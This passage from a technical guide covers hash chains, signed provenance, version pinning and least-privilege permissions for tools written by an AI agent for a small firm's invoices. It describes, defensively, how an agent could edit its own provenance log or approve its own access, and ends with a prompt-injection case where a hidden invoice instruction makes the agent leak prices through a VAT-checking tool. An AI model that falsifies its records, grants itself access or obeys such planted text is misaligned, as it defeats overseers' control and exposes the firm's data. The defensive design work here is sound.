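**hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)**

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces. If someone changes an old entry, the stored hashes no longer match from that point on. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a hash-chained record for AI systems that adds only tens of microseconds per event, and its checker detected every alteration in 2,000 random trials.

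Whoever controls the log can still tamper with it undetected. They can delete the newest entries, and the rest will still pass the check, according to the documentation of *arcaeon ledger*, a small logging tool. They can also change an old entry and recompute all the hashes after it. An outsider who holds a recent hash can detect both kinds of tampering. For example, the bookkeeper could email the latest hash to the firm's accountant each month, which would leave only the entries added since the last email unprotected.

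A digital signature adds an identity. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed those exact bytes. in-toto, an open framework for claims about how software is produced, provides a standard form for the content. An attestation in this form might read:

```
subject:    parse_invoice.py  (SHA-256 a41c…)
type:       how this file was produced
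content:    run 0630-4, model 5.2, harness 4.1,
            sample invoices and instructions, each with its hash
signed by:  the harness's key
```

In-toto's *Statement layer specification* matches an attestation to a file by hash alone. The attestation remains valid if the firm renames the file, and it does not apply to a different file called parse_invoice.py.

The value of a signature depends on how hard it is to obtain one for a false record. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades this. The levels in SLSA's *Build* guide are:

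| Level | Requirement | Difficulty of forging the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There is no record |
| 1 | A record of who built the software, how and from what | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Requires a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | The platform also keeps separate runs from influencing one another and hides the signing key from the steps it runs | Beyond most attackers |

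SLSA defines these levels for software packages, but the firm can apply them by treating the harness as the build platform. An unsigned record in the project folder would then reach level 1 at best. Level 3 would require a signing key that no code written by the agent can reach. It would also require runs to be isolated from one another, which is awkward for an agent with a tool library, because the library exists so that one run can help another. The VAT table passed from one run to the next in this way. The firm could come close to level 3 by letting information pass between runs only as files that the harness hashes and lists as inputs.

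A public append-only log also lets outsiders check that nobody has removed an entry. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which lists the certificates that identify websites. The firm could publish the hash of each attestation in such a log without revealing its suppliers' invoices.

| Technique | What it proves | Whom the firm must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The file is identical to one that somebody hashed earlier | Whoever supplied the earlier hash |
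| Hash chain | Nobody changed the entries covered by a hash that an outsider holds | Whoever wrote the entries, and the outsider |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key signed these bytes | The key's holder, and whoever vouches for the key |
| in-toto attestation | The signer made a certain claim about this file | The signer's honesty and knowledge |
| SLSA level 3 record | A hardened platform recorded how it built the file | The platform's operator, and whoever supplied the inputs |
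| Public append-only log | An entry existed by a certain date and is still there | Outsiders who watch the log for false entries |

### K-Dense BYOK: a working example

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a free research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer and keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, methods and decisions. It corrects an entry by adding a new one, and the old entry stays visible but struck through. The application itself records the agent's actions in a provenance log. Each line lists the tool, its inputs, the time, the run, the model and the files read or written, with a SHA-256 hash of each file.

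The application labels every link between a step and a file. If a tool names the file it edits, the link is "observed". Shell commands are harder to trace, so the application compares the working folder before and after each one. It labels a change "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have caused it. A link supported only by the model's own statement is "declared", and the application never changes that to a stronger label.

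The hashes also reveal outdated claims. An agent might describe a figure in the notebook, then find a bug and redraw the figure. The description would still look right, but the application would mark the cited file as "stale". The same mechanism could flag the bookkeeper's approval of parse_invoice if anyone edited the function afterwards.

Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the log. It omits the versions of Python, its libraries and the application, as well as the random seeds. It cannot capture what a command did internally, and it misses work on remote machines. It detects changes from a file's size and modification time, so it misses a rewrite that preserves both. For parse_invoice, such a log would record the hash a41c… but not the PDF library's version, 2.8, even though a new version could change what the function returns.

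The paper's title calls the notebook hash-chained, and the agent has no tool for writing to the provenance log. But the log is a text file in the project folder, and the agent can run shell commands with all the user's permissions, so it could presumably edit the log. A hash chain would expose the edit only if someone kept a recent hash where the agent couldn't change it.

Brueckner and colleagues also compared the system with two commercial platforms on 20 research tasks. The system included a description of the software environment in its results for all 20 tasks, while neither platform did so for any, even though one of them ran the same model. The agent wrote these description files itself, so the comparison did not measure the log's accuracy. The researchers work for the company that makes the system, and they used a single AI judge to score the results. One of the two platforms does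 keep such information inside its application, according to its maker.

### Does signed provenance make a tool trustworthy?

A tool that a firm receives from elsewhere can be malicious even when its provenance record has a valid signature and names a reputable source. In May 2026, attackers hijacked a legitimate project's release process and published 84 malicious packages, whose provenance named the correct source and workflow, according to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). Kurmi (2026), of the security company that detected the attack, reports that the records were valid at SLSA's level 3.

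The reasoning can also fail without an attacker. Every statement in parse_invoice's record could be true and properly signed, but the tool would still enter 2 July as 7 February.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap. The paper's system gives each claim in an agent's answer a receipt that links the claim to the passage it cites and to the run that produced it. The researchers tampered with valid receipts in 144 trials, for instance by altering a quotation or the order of events, and the checker rejected all of them. But it accepted all 16 misleading claims they tried, because the receipts were intact and the claims shared enough words with the cited passages to pass a simple test of support. A stricter test still accepted about 7% of unsupported claims in a separate set of examples. The researchers also assume that the software recording the run can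 be trusted.

Signed provenance is still useful because it shows that an earlier check applies to the file at hand. The rationale for SLSA is that people can review source code carefully and then run different code if someone changes it before it reaches them. If the bookkeeper has tested version a41c… on invoices from every supplier, a matching hash and a valid signature let a colleague rely on those tests. The colleague's confidence should depend on how good the tests were.

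### Merged tools and untrusted text

If the agent merges parse_invoice and parse_credit_note into a single function, the new function derives from both parents and inherits all their sources, so a search for everything affected by the web page must find it too. The parents' tests and approvals do not carry over, since they apply to files with different hashes. A high SLSA level for the merged function does not cover its parents either. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a level applies to a single build and sets no requirements for the software that went into it. If nobody knows where parse_credit_note came from, the merged function's record should list it as a parent of unknown origin.

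An agent can also merge tools without anyone noticing, by reading one and reproducing part of it in another. The harness would log that the run used the first tool, but not that the second contains some of its code. Comparing the two files may reveal the copying, but it will be harder to detect if the agent rewrote the code.

Untrusted text in the prompt creates a similar uncertainty. The cautious approach is to mark everything an agent produces after reading an outside page as possibly affected. But if the agent saves anything from that run in the firm's instructions, the mark spreads to every later run and soon no longer separates safe tools from suspect ones. Some of the systems that Wang and colleagues survey instead trace individual values, such as the recipient of an email, to the text that supplied them. That would work well for a VAT rate, which is easy to match with its source, but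 it is much harder to trace the effect of a sentence that persuaded the agent to skip a check.

### Self-written records and retired models

If the agent writes its own provenance record, a signature proves only that the record has not changed since the agent signed it. The W3C model allows a set of provenance statements, called a bundle, to have its own provenance, so the firm can record that the agent wrote one bundle and the harness another. If the bundles differ on which files went into parse_invoice, the bookkeeper knows which to check first. The signing key should belong to the harness and stay out of the sandbox, because otherwise the agent's code could sign a false record in the harness's name.

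If the provider withdraws model 5.2 next year, the firm can still check the old hashes and signatures. It can also still run parse_invoice if it has kept the code, the right version of Python and the PDF library. Keeping them takes some care. Brueckner and colleagues cite a study by Samuel and Mietchen (2024) of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose listed software could be installed. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and only 879 gave the original result, although no language model was involved.

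The firm loses the ability to repeat the process that created the function. An exact repeat was never certain, because a hosted model can produce different code from the same prompt. The greater loss is that nobody can now remove a source and run the same model again to test whether that source influenced the code. A newer model might respond differently to the same page, so testing with it would not settle the question.

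The firm should therefore run any such test when it admits the tool. It could have the model write the function five times with the web page's information and five times without it, then compare the results on the labelled invoices. At 12,000 tokens per attempt and €10 per million tokens, the ten attempts would cost €1.20. They would show whether the page made an obvious difference but could easily miss a rare one.

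## Versions, repair and withdrawal

In September the bookkeeper asks the agent to correct the date error in parse_invoice. The corrected file has a new content hash, so her approval and the old test results do not apply to it. But she and the firm's instructions still use the name parse_invoice. Whether it is the same tool depends on whether a tool is identified by its content or its name.

### When a changed program is still the same tool

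A tool has a name, an interface (here, its declared inputs and outputs), a behaviour and the exact bytes of its code. A change to one can leave others as they were:

| Change | Name | Interface | Behaviour | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent adds a comment to the code | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| The agent corrects the American dates | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| The function also returns the due date | Same | Different | Different | Different |
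| The firm lists the same file as read_invoice | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| A new PDF library extracts text in another order | Same | Same | Different | Same |

Wang, Guarino and colleagues (2014), in *Software as a Social Artifact*, argue that intended purpose determines whether software remains the same over time. Changing one character produces different code, but the program remains the same as long as its makers intend it to carry out the same algorithm. If they replace the algorithm but keep the function, they have a new program within the same software system. The product, at the highest level, serves a need in the world, which is why people regard Microsoft Word as the same product after decades of changes.

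On this view the corrected function is still parse_invoice, because the firm always intended it to record the right date. That is a good reason to keep the name but not the approval, since a tool with the right purpose can still do the wrong thing. Wang and Guarino's paper also distinguishes a revision, which replaces an earlier version, from a variant, which exists beside it. A separate function for American invoices would be a variant.

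Developers use several identifiers for versions, and they guarantee different things:

| Identifier | What it identifies | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Version number, such as 1.2.1 | The release to which the publisher gave that number | The files, if the publisher can replace them |
| Movable tag, such as "latest" | Whatever release the tag points to now | The release itself |
| Content hash | The exact bytes of a file | Everything outside the file |
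| Lock file | The exact version of every library a program installs | Web pages, remote services and hosted models |

Many publishers follow semantic versioning, which He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) explain in *Pinning Is Futile*. After version 1.2.1, a release that fixes a bug is numbered 1.2.2, one that adds a feature 1.3.0 and one that breaks existing uses 2.0.0. The publisher chooses the number and can misjudge whether a change will break existing uses. Correcting the American dates looks like a bug fix, but if the bookkeeper has already set the ledger to swap the day and month for that supplier, the fix would make those dates wrong again.

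A tag doesn't reliably identify one version of a tool, because it can be changed to point to different code. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* reports that attackers did this on 24 June 2026 to the tags of a widely used release tool on GitHub. A high version number also doesn't mean that a tool is mature. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found one skill with 72 versions, and found that some long release histories contained no substantive changes.

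### Unchanged code that begins to fail

The behaviour of parse_invoice also depends on its PDF library and its table of VAT rates. If it sent scans to a language model, it would depend on that model too. Remote tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the tools MCP servers originally offered, and deprecated 22.1% of them, by the servers' latest versions.

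Some of these changes produce no error. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, examined GitHub's MCP server, which lets an agent create a repository (a folder for code). Versions 1.3 and 1.4 both accept a call that gives only the repository's name, but version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. In other servers, a tool's behaviour changed while its description stayed the same, so comparing descriptions would not have revealed the difference.

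Checking everything a tool mentions produces too many false alarms. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists eight kinds of change that can break a skill, including moved web addresses, renamed data fields and new login methods. A simple monitor that tested every address and version number raised false alarms in 40% of cases where nothing relevant had changed. The paper's system, SkillGuard, first identifies which details the skill needs to work, such as a version number in an installation command but not one in a comment. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed and, with the best model, found 76% of the known problems.

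A model also repaired far more skills in one round when it was told which assumption had failed (78%) than when it was told only that a skill was out of date (10%). The check for many of these repairs tested only whether the new value had replaced the old one, so some repaired skills may still not work.

Agents already do much of this upkeep. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced the histories of 3,159 skills and found that over a third of the revisions carried the signature of an AI agent or other bot. But agents often update too little or too much. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the official changes in 105 software releases and asked them to update skills written for the previous release. The models scored between 29.9% and 69.7% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and unnecessary edits. GPT-5.4 changed about three-quarters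 of the lines that the releases had made obsolete, but 44% of the lines it changed were other lines. Newer models probably do better, but the firm should still test both what an upkeep agent edits and what it leaves alone.

### Three inconsistencies in Amazon's data

The tools that Amazon's pipeline made for its warehouse agent exposed three faults in the data systems they query. Each call logs the tool's version, inputs and outputs, and a monitoring agent reviews the logs in batches. Kujanpää and colleagues report these faults:

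- **A field had different types** in the offline and live systems. Agents writing fresh code had silently adapted to the difference, but the stored tool raised the same exception every time, which led the team to the field.
- **A count was cumulative.** The written procedure referred to events that were currently active, but the live system reported every event so far. The tool passed its offline tests, and the monitoring agent later noticed that it was answering "true" unusually often.
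- **Percentages became decimals.** A data source began returning 0.75 instead of 75 without notice. The monitoring agent noticed the shift in the values.

The change to decimals shows how a tool can fail without crashing. Suppose a tool checks whether a conveyor is more than 80% full. Once the source reports 0.95 instead of 95, the tool compares 0.95 with 80 and returns "no", however full the conveyor is.

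A stored tool makes such changes easier to see because its code stays fixed, so a sudden shift in its outputs must come from its inputs or surroundings. When an agent writes new code for each alarm, differences in the code also affect the results and can hide a change in the data. New code has an advantage too, since it handled the differing field type that the stored tool failed to handle. Amazon's agent gets some of both benefits because it goes back to writing code when a tool crashes, while the log still records the failure.

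Amazon corrects a tool by rerunning the pipeline. The new version goes into use only after it passes the held-out cases and a person reviews it. The agent is not tied to a particular version, so Amazon can deploy a correction or reverse it by changing a setting, without retraining the agent. Amazon has not yet needed to reverse a correction. The three discoveries do not show how many other changes the monitoring missed.

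### A fix that breaks another supplier

The bookkeeper's agent has one failing case, the American invoice dated 07/02/2026. Because the invoice is in dollars, the agent adds a rule that reads the month first whenever the currency is USD. The invoice now gets the right date, but the rule can misread invoices from a Dutch supplier that also bills the firm in dollars and writes the day first.

Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Under Change*, separate the tasks that an update should repair from "protected" tasks, which worked before and must still work. An update succeeds only if both groups pass, the tool obeys any new rules and it produces the required output. A check that times out or gives an unclear result counts as a failure, and the old version stays in use. The firm's tests might give these results:

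| Invoice | Correct date | Old version | Currency rule | Supplier list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, 07/02/2026, USD | 2 July | **7 February** | 2 July | 2 July |
| Dutch, 03/08/2026, USD | 3 August | 3 August | **8 March** | 3 August |
| German, 05.08.2026, EUR | 5 August | 5 August | 5 August | 5 August |

The Dutch invoice is a protected case. Nobody had complained about it, so the tests would include it only if the firm kept a labelled invoice from every supplier. When the currency rule fails on it, the agent writes a second candidate that looks up each supplier's date format in a list. If the supplier is not on the list and the date is ambiguous, the function stops with an error.

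A list of dependencies and assumptions could have exposed the bad rule before any test ran:

```
candidate 1
needs:    PDF library 3.0            (was 2.8)
          VAT table 5d02…            (unchanged)
assumes:  invoices in US dollars write the month first     (new)
          all other invoices write the day first
```

The bookkeeper knows that the Dutch supplier bills in dollars, so she can reject the new assumption immediately. The list also shows that the sandbox installed a newer PDF library, which has nothing to do with dates. If the firm accepted both changes together and a fault appeared later, it would be harder to tell which change caused it. The agent should therefore go back to version 2.8, rerun the tests and leave the new library for a separate update.

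Small edits also reduce the risk of damaging parts that already work. Yuan and colleagues ran four sequences of 16 updates on a stored skill. When a model rewrote everything each time, the skill was in the correct state after 56 of the 64 updates. Their system, which makes limited edits, checks them and restores saved versions when needed, got all 64 right and used 96% fewer tokens. The comparison does not show how much each of those features contributed.

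### The life of a version

The second candidate can now go through the following stages:

| Stage | What happens to parse_invoice | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | It runs in the sandbox on labelled invoices | It passes every test, and the bookkeeper accepts its assumptions |
| Parallel trial | It reads new invoices beside the old version, but its rows go to a separate file | The bookkeeper can explain every difference |
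| Promotion | The harness changes the version pin to the new hash | The next run uses the new version |
| Monitoring | The harness logs each call and checks the rows | A check fails, or a dependency changes |
| Repair | The agent writes a new candidate | The new candidate begins at the first stage |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier pin | A repaired version is ready |
| Retirement | New tasks can no longer call it, but the firm keeps its file and records | Nobody needs the records any more |

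In the parallel trial, the two versions should differ only on the American supplier's dates. Any other difference needs an explanation. Amazon tests whole agents in a similar way. A candidate agent handles live alarms alongside the current one without affecting the outcome, and people review the discrepancies.

A parallel trial cannot reveal a mistake that both versions make, and a short one may miss rare cases. If the Dutch supplier sends one invoice every three months, a one-month trial has about a one in three chance of including one. The harness must also block any actions the new version would take. This is easy for parse_invoice, which only returns rows, but a tool that pays suppliers would need a simulated bank to receive its payments.

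The harness could monitor the function with a simple check that flags any invoice dated more than 60 days before the firm processes it. This would have caught the American invoice, which was entered as 7 February and processed 174 days later, on 31 July. It would miss an invoice of 8 July that the function read as 7 August, so the harness should also reject dates in the future.

Each repaired version needs its own approval. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that an agent should be unable to alter a skill during a session that uses it. An approved change creates a new skill, which needs verification before the next session, and the log includes the hashes from before and after the change.

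An old interface needs a retirement date, because people tend to keep using it while it works. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) notes that the MCP specification sets no date for retiring its older versions. The firm could announce that the old parse_invoice will stop accepting calls at the end of October, which gives anyone who still uses it a month to switch.

### Rollback and withdrawal

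A rollback makes an earlier version current again. It is quick if the firm has kept the old file and its libraries, but it can't reverse changes outside the firm's control. It would not have helped when Amazon's data source changed to decimals, because an older version of the tool would also have been written for percentages. Rolling back parse_invoice would also bring back the American date error, so the harness would have to send that supplier's invoices to the bookkeeper in the meantime.

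The saved version may itself be faulty. In Yuan and colleagues' rewriting test, all eight failures came from one mistake, which lasted from the eighth update to the fifteenth and was saved in a checkpoint. Restoring that checkpoint brought the mistake back. The firm should therefore run the current tests on an old version before restoring it.

A rollback can also change the meaning of calls that are already waiting. In one of Kim and Kang's experiments, a model prepared a call that would create a private repository under version 1.4 of GitHub's server, which was then in use. The researchers rolled the server back to version 1.3 before releasing the call, and the same call now requested a public repository. Explicitly setting the repository to private in the call avoided the problem. The harness could also cancel waiting calls after a version change and have the agent prepare them again.

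Withdrawal goes further than rollback. Its purpose is to stop a harmful version from running anywhere and to deal with what it has already done. If the firm withdraws version a41c…, it has to look for several things:

| What to find | Where to look | What the search may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Every machine and library, by hash | Copies with even one changed character |
| Altered copies | Similar code and records of copying | Code that an agent has rewritten |
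| Tools built on it | "Derived from" links in the provenance record | Copying that nobody recorded |
| Programs that require it | Version pins and lock files | Programs outside the firm |
| Its results | Ledger rows that the record links to a41c… | Figures that people have copied elsewhere |

Copies of a skill can spread widely. *Skillware* (Fan and Lan, 2026) cites a study that found 3,709 links between skills in public registries and skills in people's own repositories. Many people modify a skill after copying it, so a search by hash would not find their versions.

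The results may be harder to correct than the tool. The bookkeeper can use the provenance record to find every row that a41c… created for the American supplier, then correct the dates. But if the firm has already filed a tax return for the period, correcting the ledger will not change the return, and the accountant has to decide whether to amend it.

Deleting the file can break other programs that depend on it. He et al. point out that projects may fail to install when a registry takes down a release they need. The firm should instead mark a41c… as withdrawn, have the harness refuse to run it, and give the reason and the replacement. The firm should also keep a copy that investigators can read but agents cannot call.

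### What a version pin does not cover

Suppose parse_invoice downloaded its VAT rates from a web page on every run instead of storing them. The pin to a41c… would cover the page's address, which is in the code, but not the rates. The page's owner could change the rates, and the hash would still match.

The same problem arises when a skill tells the agent to fetch its latest instructions from a website. Whoever controls the site can replace harmless instructions after a reviewer has approved them. If the tool fetches code instead, it runs a program that never went through the admission test.

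A remote tool can change even when its address is pinned. In Kim and Kang's rollback experiment, the operators replaced every copy of the program while the tool's address and name stayed the same. A hosted model presents a similar risk if its provider can update it without changing its name.

Where possible, the firm should save outside content with the tool, so that the tool's hash or lock file covers it. If the content has to stay elsewhere, the harness can compare the content's hash with the approved one and stop if they differ. A hash check does not work for information that must change, such as exchange rates, so the function should at least check that those values have the expected form and size, and log them. Such a check would reject a VAT rate of 0.19 where the function expects 19.

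Workloft's *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (2026) describes a daily check of 60 skills, plugins and software packages on one machine against pinned hashes. The check takes about six seconds and handled all ten test cases correctly, including an edit that kept a file's size and timestamp. The firm notes that a person must still read each change, since a new hash does not show whether the change is safe. The check also could not detect changes to a web page that one of the skills reads.

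### Automatic updates or pinned versions

A program that updates automatically gets security fixes quickly, but it also gets new bugs and malicious releases. Pinning a version prevents unexpected changes but leaves known faults in place until somebody updates the program.

A study by He and colleagues estimated the drawbacks of pinning for JavaScript projects by simulating how their libraries would have changed over 12 months. Projects that pinned the libraries they used directly had an average of 8.8 outdated ones, compared with 6.0 for projects that accepted updates. Projects that pinned were also more exposed to known vulnerabilities. The simulation assumed that nobody updated a pin by hand, so a careful team would do better.

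Pinning could even increase the risk from malicious updates. If two libraries require different exact versions of a third, the JavaScript package manager npm installs both, and each may bring in further libraries that update automatically. In He and colleagues' model, this effect outweighed the benefit of pinning in projects with more than 498 libraries. A lock file avoids the problem for a finished application because it also fixes the versions of indirect libraries, though creating a new lock file can bring in new versions. The parse_invoice tool probably uses only a few libraries, and Python handles conflicts differently, so the finding is mainly a reason to lock all of its libraries, including the indirect ones.

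Waiting a few days before accepting a new release is a compromise. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of JavaScript packages with more than two billion weekly downloads. They were available for about two hours, long enough for automatic tools to pick them up. GitHub's update service, Dependabot, now waits at least three days before proposing an update, except for security updates (GitHub, *The case for a cooldown*). Willison (2026) lists seven package managers that added or improved similar settings between September 2025 and April 2026.

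A short wait works best for popular packages, where many people are looking for problems. He and colleagues cite an older study in which malicious packages stayed available for an average of 209 days. GitHub also warns that a delay does little against malicious code that stays dormant. Workloft waits 14 days before it trusts a changed skill again, but allows an exception if someone gives a written reason.

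For the small firm, it makes sense to pin parse_invoice and lock its libraries, then test ordinary updates once a month before the invoices arrive. Security fixes should go through the same tests as soon as they appear. Somebody also has to be responsible for moving the pin to the new version. Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, recommends giving every skill a named owner and removing any that loses its owner. Without an owner for parse_invoice, the firm could have a corrected version in its library and still enter July purchases in February.

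## Permissions: who may run a generated tool and what it may touch

A version pin fixes which code runs, but the harm that code can do also depends on what it can access. If parse_invoice can read only a single PDF, it can leak very little, but the same code could send every supplier's prices to a stranger if it had the whole invoice folder and an internet connection. The firm has to decide what each person may do with the function, and what the function may do on their behalf.

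### Five rights over a tool

People and agents can hold five separate rights over a stored tool:

| Right | What the holder can do | Who might hold it for parse_invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Add a new candidate to the tool library | Any of the firm's agents |
| Read | See the code and the data stored with it | The bookkeeper and the agent that repairs tools |
| Run | Call the version in general use | Agents that work on purchases |
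| Change | Submit a new version | The agent that repairs tools |
| Approve | Put a version into general use | The bookkeeper |

In an ordinary shared folder, anyone with full access holds all five rights. This is risky because whoever can both change a tool and approve the change gains the access of everyone who runs it. For example, an agent with both rights could add a line to parse_invoice that saves a copy of each invoice, including invoices the agent itself cannot open.

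An agent can be allowed to run a tool without being allowed to read its code. The corrected parse_invoice, for example, contains a list of suppliers and their date formats, and an agent that deals with one supplier has no reason to see the others' names.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege, set out by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, is that each user and program should get only the access it needs for its job. This is hard to apply to agents, and Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to do it when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A stored tool is an easier case because its code stays the same from run to run. The harness can record which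 files and connections the tool uses during its admission test, and the firm can grant access to only those. If the tool later needs something else, the call fails and somebody can look into it.

Organisations often grant access by role, a set of rights attached to a job. Roles are easy to manage but coarse. If a firm gives several agents the role "purchasing", each can open every invoice. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents' identities, notes that broad roles remain a problem and that moving to a modern access system does not automatically fix this.

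Access by capability is narrower. A capability is an unforgeable token that lets its holder use one resource in a set way, such as reading 1043.pdf. The harness could open that file and pass parse_invoice a read-only handle to it. The function then couldn't open any other file, whatever path the caller supplied.

Capabilities help prevent a mistake called the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using its own authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, and a user asked it to save output under the name of the billing file in that folder. The compiler overwrote the bills, which the user could not have done directly.

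The same could happen with parse_invoice. If the function can open the whole invoice folder, an agent without access to the German supplier's invoices can call it with the path to one of them and read the rows it returns. This would happen even though the function has no bug and works as described.

### A rule for each call

A workable rule is that a call may do only what the caller's rights, the tool's permission manifest and the current task's policy all allow. If each of these is a set of permitted actions, then:

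**Allowed = Caller ∩ Manifest ∩ Task**

The permission manifest is a declaration of the files, networks, credentials and other tools that a tool may use. For parse_invoice it could be:

```
reads:        the file passed as file_path, if it is in the invoice folder
writes:       a temporary folder, which the harness empties after each call
network:      none
credentials:  none
other tools:  none
```

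Suppose the bookkeeper was logged in as an administrator on 30 June when the agent wrote parse_invoice, so that session could open every invoice and change the ledger. In November the firm sets up another agent to answer the Dutch supplier's questions about payments. This agent may read that supplier's invoices and email the supplier. Its current task is to answer a question about October, and the task's policy allows it to read October's invoices and reply. The table shows what parse_invoice may do when this agent calls it.

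| Action by parse_invoice | Creator's session | Caller's rights | Manifest | Task's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the Dutch supplier's October invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Allowed** |
| Read the Dutch supplier's March invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Read the German supplier's October invoice | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| Email the Dutch supplier | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
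| Add a row to the ledger | Yes | No | No | No | Blocked |

The creator's session does not affect the result. The agent can still email the supplier through its own email tool, because the manifest limits only parse_invoice.

When one tool calls another, the harness should apply both manifests to the called tool, so that it never has more access than its caller. The caller's manifest must then cover everything the called tool needs, which is a good reason to keep chains of calls short.

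The rule is too strict for some useful tools. A manager who may not open individual invoices might still need to know how much the firm owes in total. A tool that adds up the invoices needs more access than the manager has, so the rule would block it. The firm could run the tool as a separate service with its own account and let it return only the total. It would need closer review than parse_invoice, because a caller can trick a program that has more authority than they do into misusing it, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

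### When a tool keeps its creator's credentials

Suppose the invoices are in cloud storage, and on 30 June the agent copied the administrator's access key into parse_invoice so the function could fetch them. The storage service would treat every call as the administrator's. The Dutch supplier's agent could fetch any invoice, and the service would log the bookkeeper as the person who opened it. Anyone who could read the code could also copy the key and use it elsewhere. If the bookkeeper left, cancelling the key would break the function for everyone, so the firm would be tempted to leave it active.

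NIST describes these as old problems that agents are bringing back. A fixed key doesn't prove who is using it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, logs and Markdown files, which include every SKILL.md. The post recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, and short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens. Some tokens also work only if the sender proves it has a matching secret key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens.

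parse_invoice should therefore hold no credentials at all. When an agent calls it, a credential broker, a separate program that holds the firm's keys, can check the caller's rights and issue a token that opens one invoice for a few minutes.

### NIST's project on agents' identities

NIST has not yet produced a standard for any of this. In its February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Candidates include OAuth, which programs use to grant one another limited access, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that others can verify. Another is Next Generation Access Control, which can change permissions in response to events. Booth and colleagues also ask how to link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them, and whether a user who is allowed to see several pieces of data separately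 may also see them combined by an agent.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The NCCoE, which runs the project, has since published a summary of them and now takes comments continuously, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which uses "SI", for superintelligence, in place of "AI"). A draft project description is still to come. NIST followed its first blog post in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

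The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. It will initially cover agents inside an organisation and leave out those from untrusted outsiders. One of the paper's questions is whether permissions can change when an agent gains new tools, but none concerns tools the agent wrote itself. Under the rule above, a stored tool needs its own identity only if it runs as a separate service.

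### Where to enforce the rule

No single program can check the whole rule, because each part of the system has access to different information.

| Place | What it can check for parse_invoice | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Who is calling, which version, and which file they name | What the code does once it starts |
| Sandbox | Every file the code opens and every program it starts | Whether the caller had a good reason |
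| Credential broker | Whether this caller may have a token for this invoice | What the code does with the contents |
| Network gateway | Where each connection goes | Secrets sent to an address that it allows |

Yu describes a check that a harness can run before each tool call. It runs after a separate check of the caller's identity and compares the request with lists of allowed folders, commands and internet domains. Current agent frameworks often scatter such checks across the code for individual tools. This is a particular problem for generated tools, because the model may leave the check out when it writes one. A single check in the harness covers every tool, including any written later.

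The programs that enforce permissions also need protection from the agent. Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's paper, proposes separate containers for the untrusted agent, a broker that grants temporary permissions, and a privileged program that carries out approved actions. If the agent could edit the broker's settings, it could approve its own requests.

A written instruction, such as "open only the Dutch supplier's invoices", gives much weaker protection. If a model follows it in 99.9% of calls, the chance of at least one violation over 300 calls is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. An attacker can raise that chance by trying different wordings until one works. Instructions are still useful because they keep the agent from wasting time on calls that the harness will block, and they can express wishes that are hard to turn into code. But a limit that the firm relies on should also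 exist outside the model. Somebody has to test the policy behind that limit too, because the limit will be applied just as reliably if the policy is wrong.

The Agent Skills format has an optional field, allowed-tools, which lists tools that are "pre-approved to run", such as Git commands or a tool that reads files. Pre-approval suggests that the harness need not ask the user first. The definition does not require the harness to block tools missing from the list, so the field is not a permission manifest. Agent Skills also labels the field experimental and warns that support may vary between agents, so the firm would have to test what its own harness does. Willison (2025) cites the field as one example of how "under-specified" the format is.

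An agent that writes a skill can also fill in this field, and would then be approving its own access. The harness should therefore treat the field as a request. It should enforce a separate manifest, stored where agents cannot edit it, that includes the hash of the skill version it applies to.

### Two harmless tools that leak data together

Suppose the library also contains check_vat_number, which sends a VAT number to a public website and returns the name of the registered company. It can use the network but cannot open files, while parse_invoice can open an invoice but cannot use the network, so neither tool could leak an invoice by itself.

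An invoice arrives with an instruction, hidden in an item's description, to verify the supplier by passing all the invoice's rows to check_vat_number. The agent complies, and the firm's prices go to the website. Both calls stay within their manifests, and the agent is allowed to make each of them.

Reviewing every combination by hand is impractical. A library of 50 tools has 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs in which one tool's output could become another's input, and longer chains are possible. The firm could stop this attack by making check_vat_number reject anything that isn't formatted as a VAT number. To protect other combinations, the harness has to track where data came from and where it may go.

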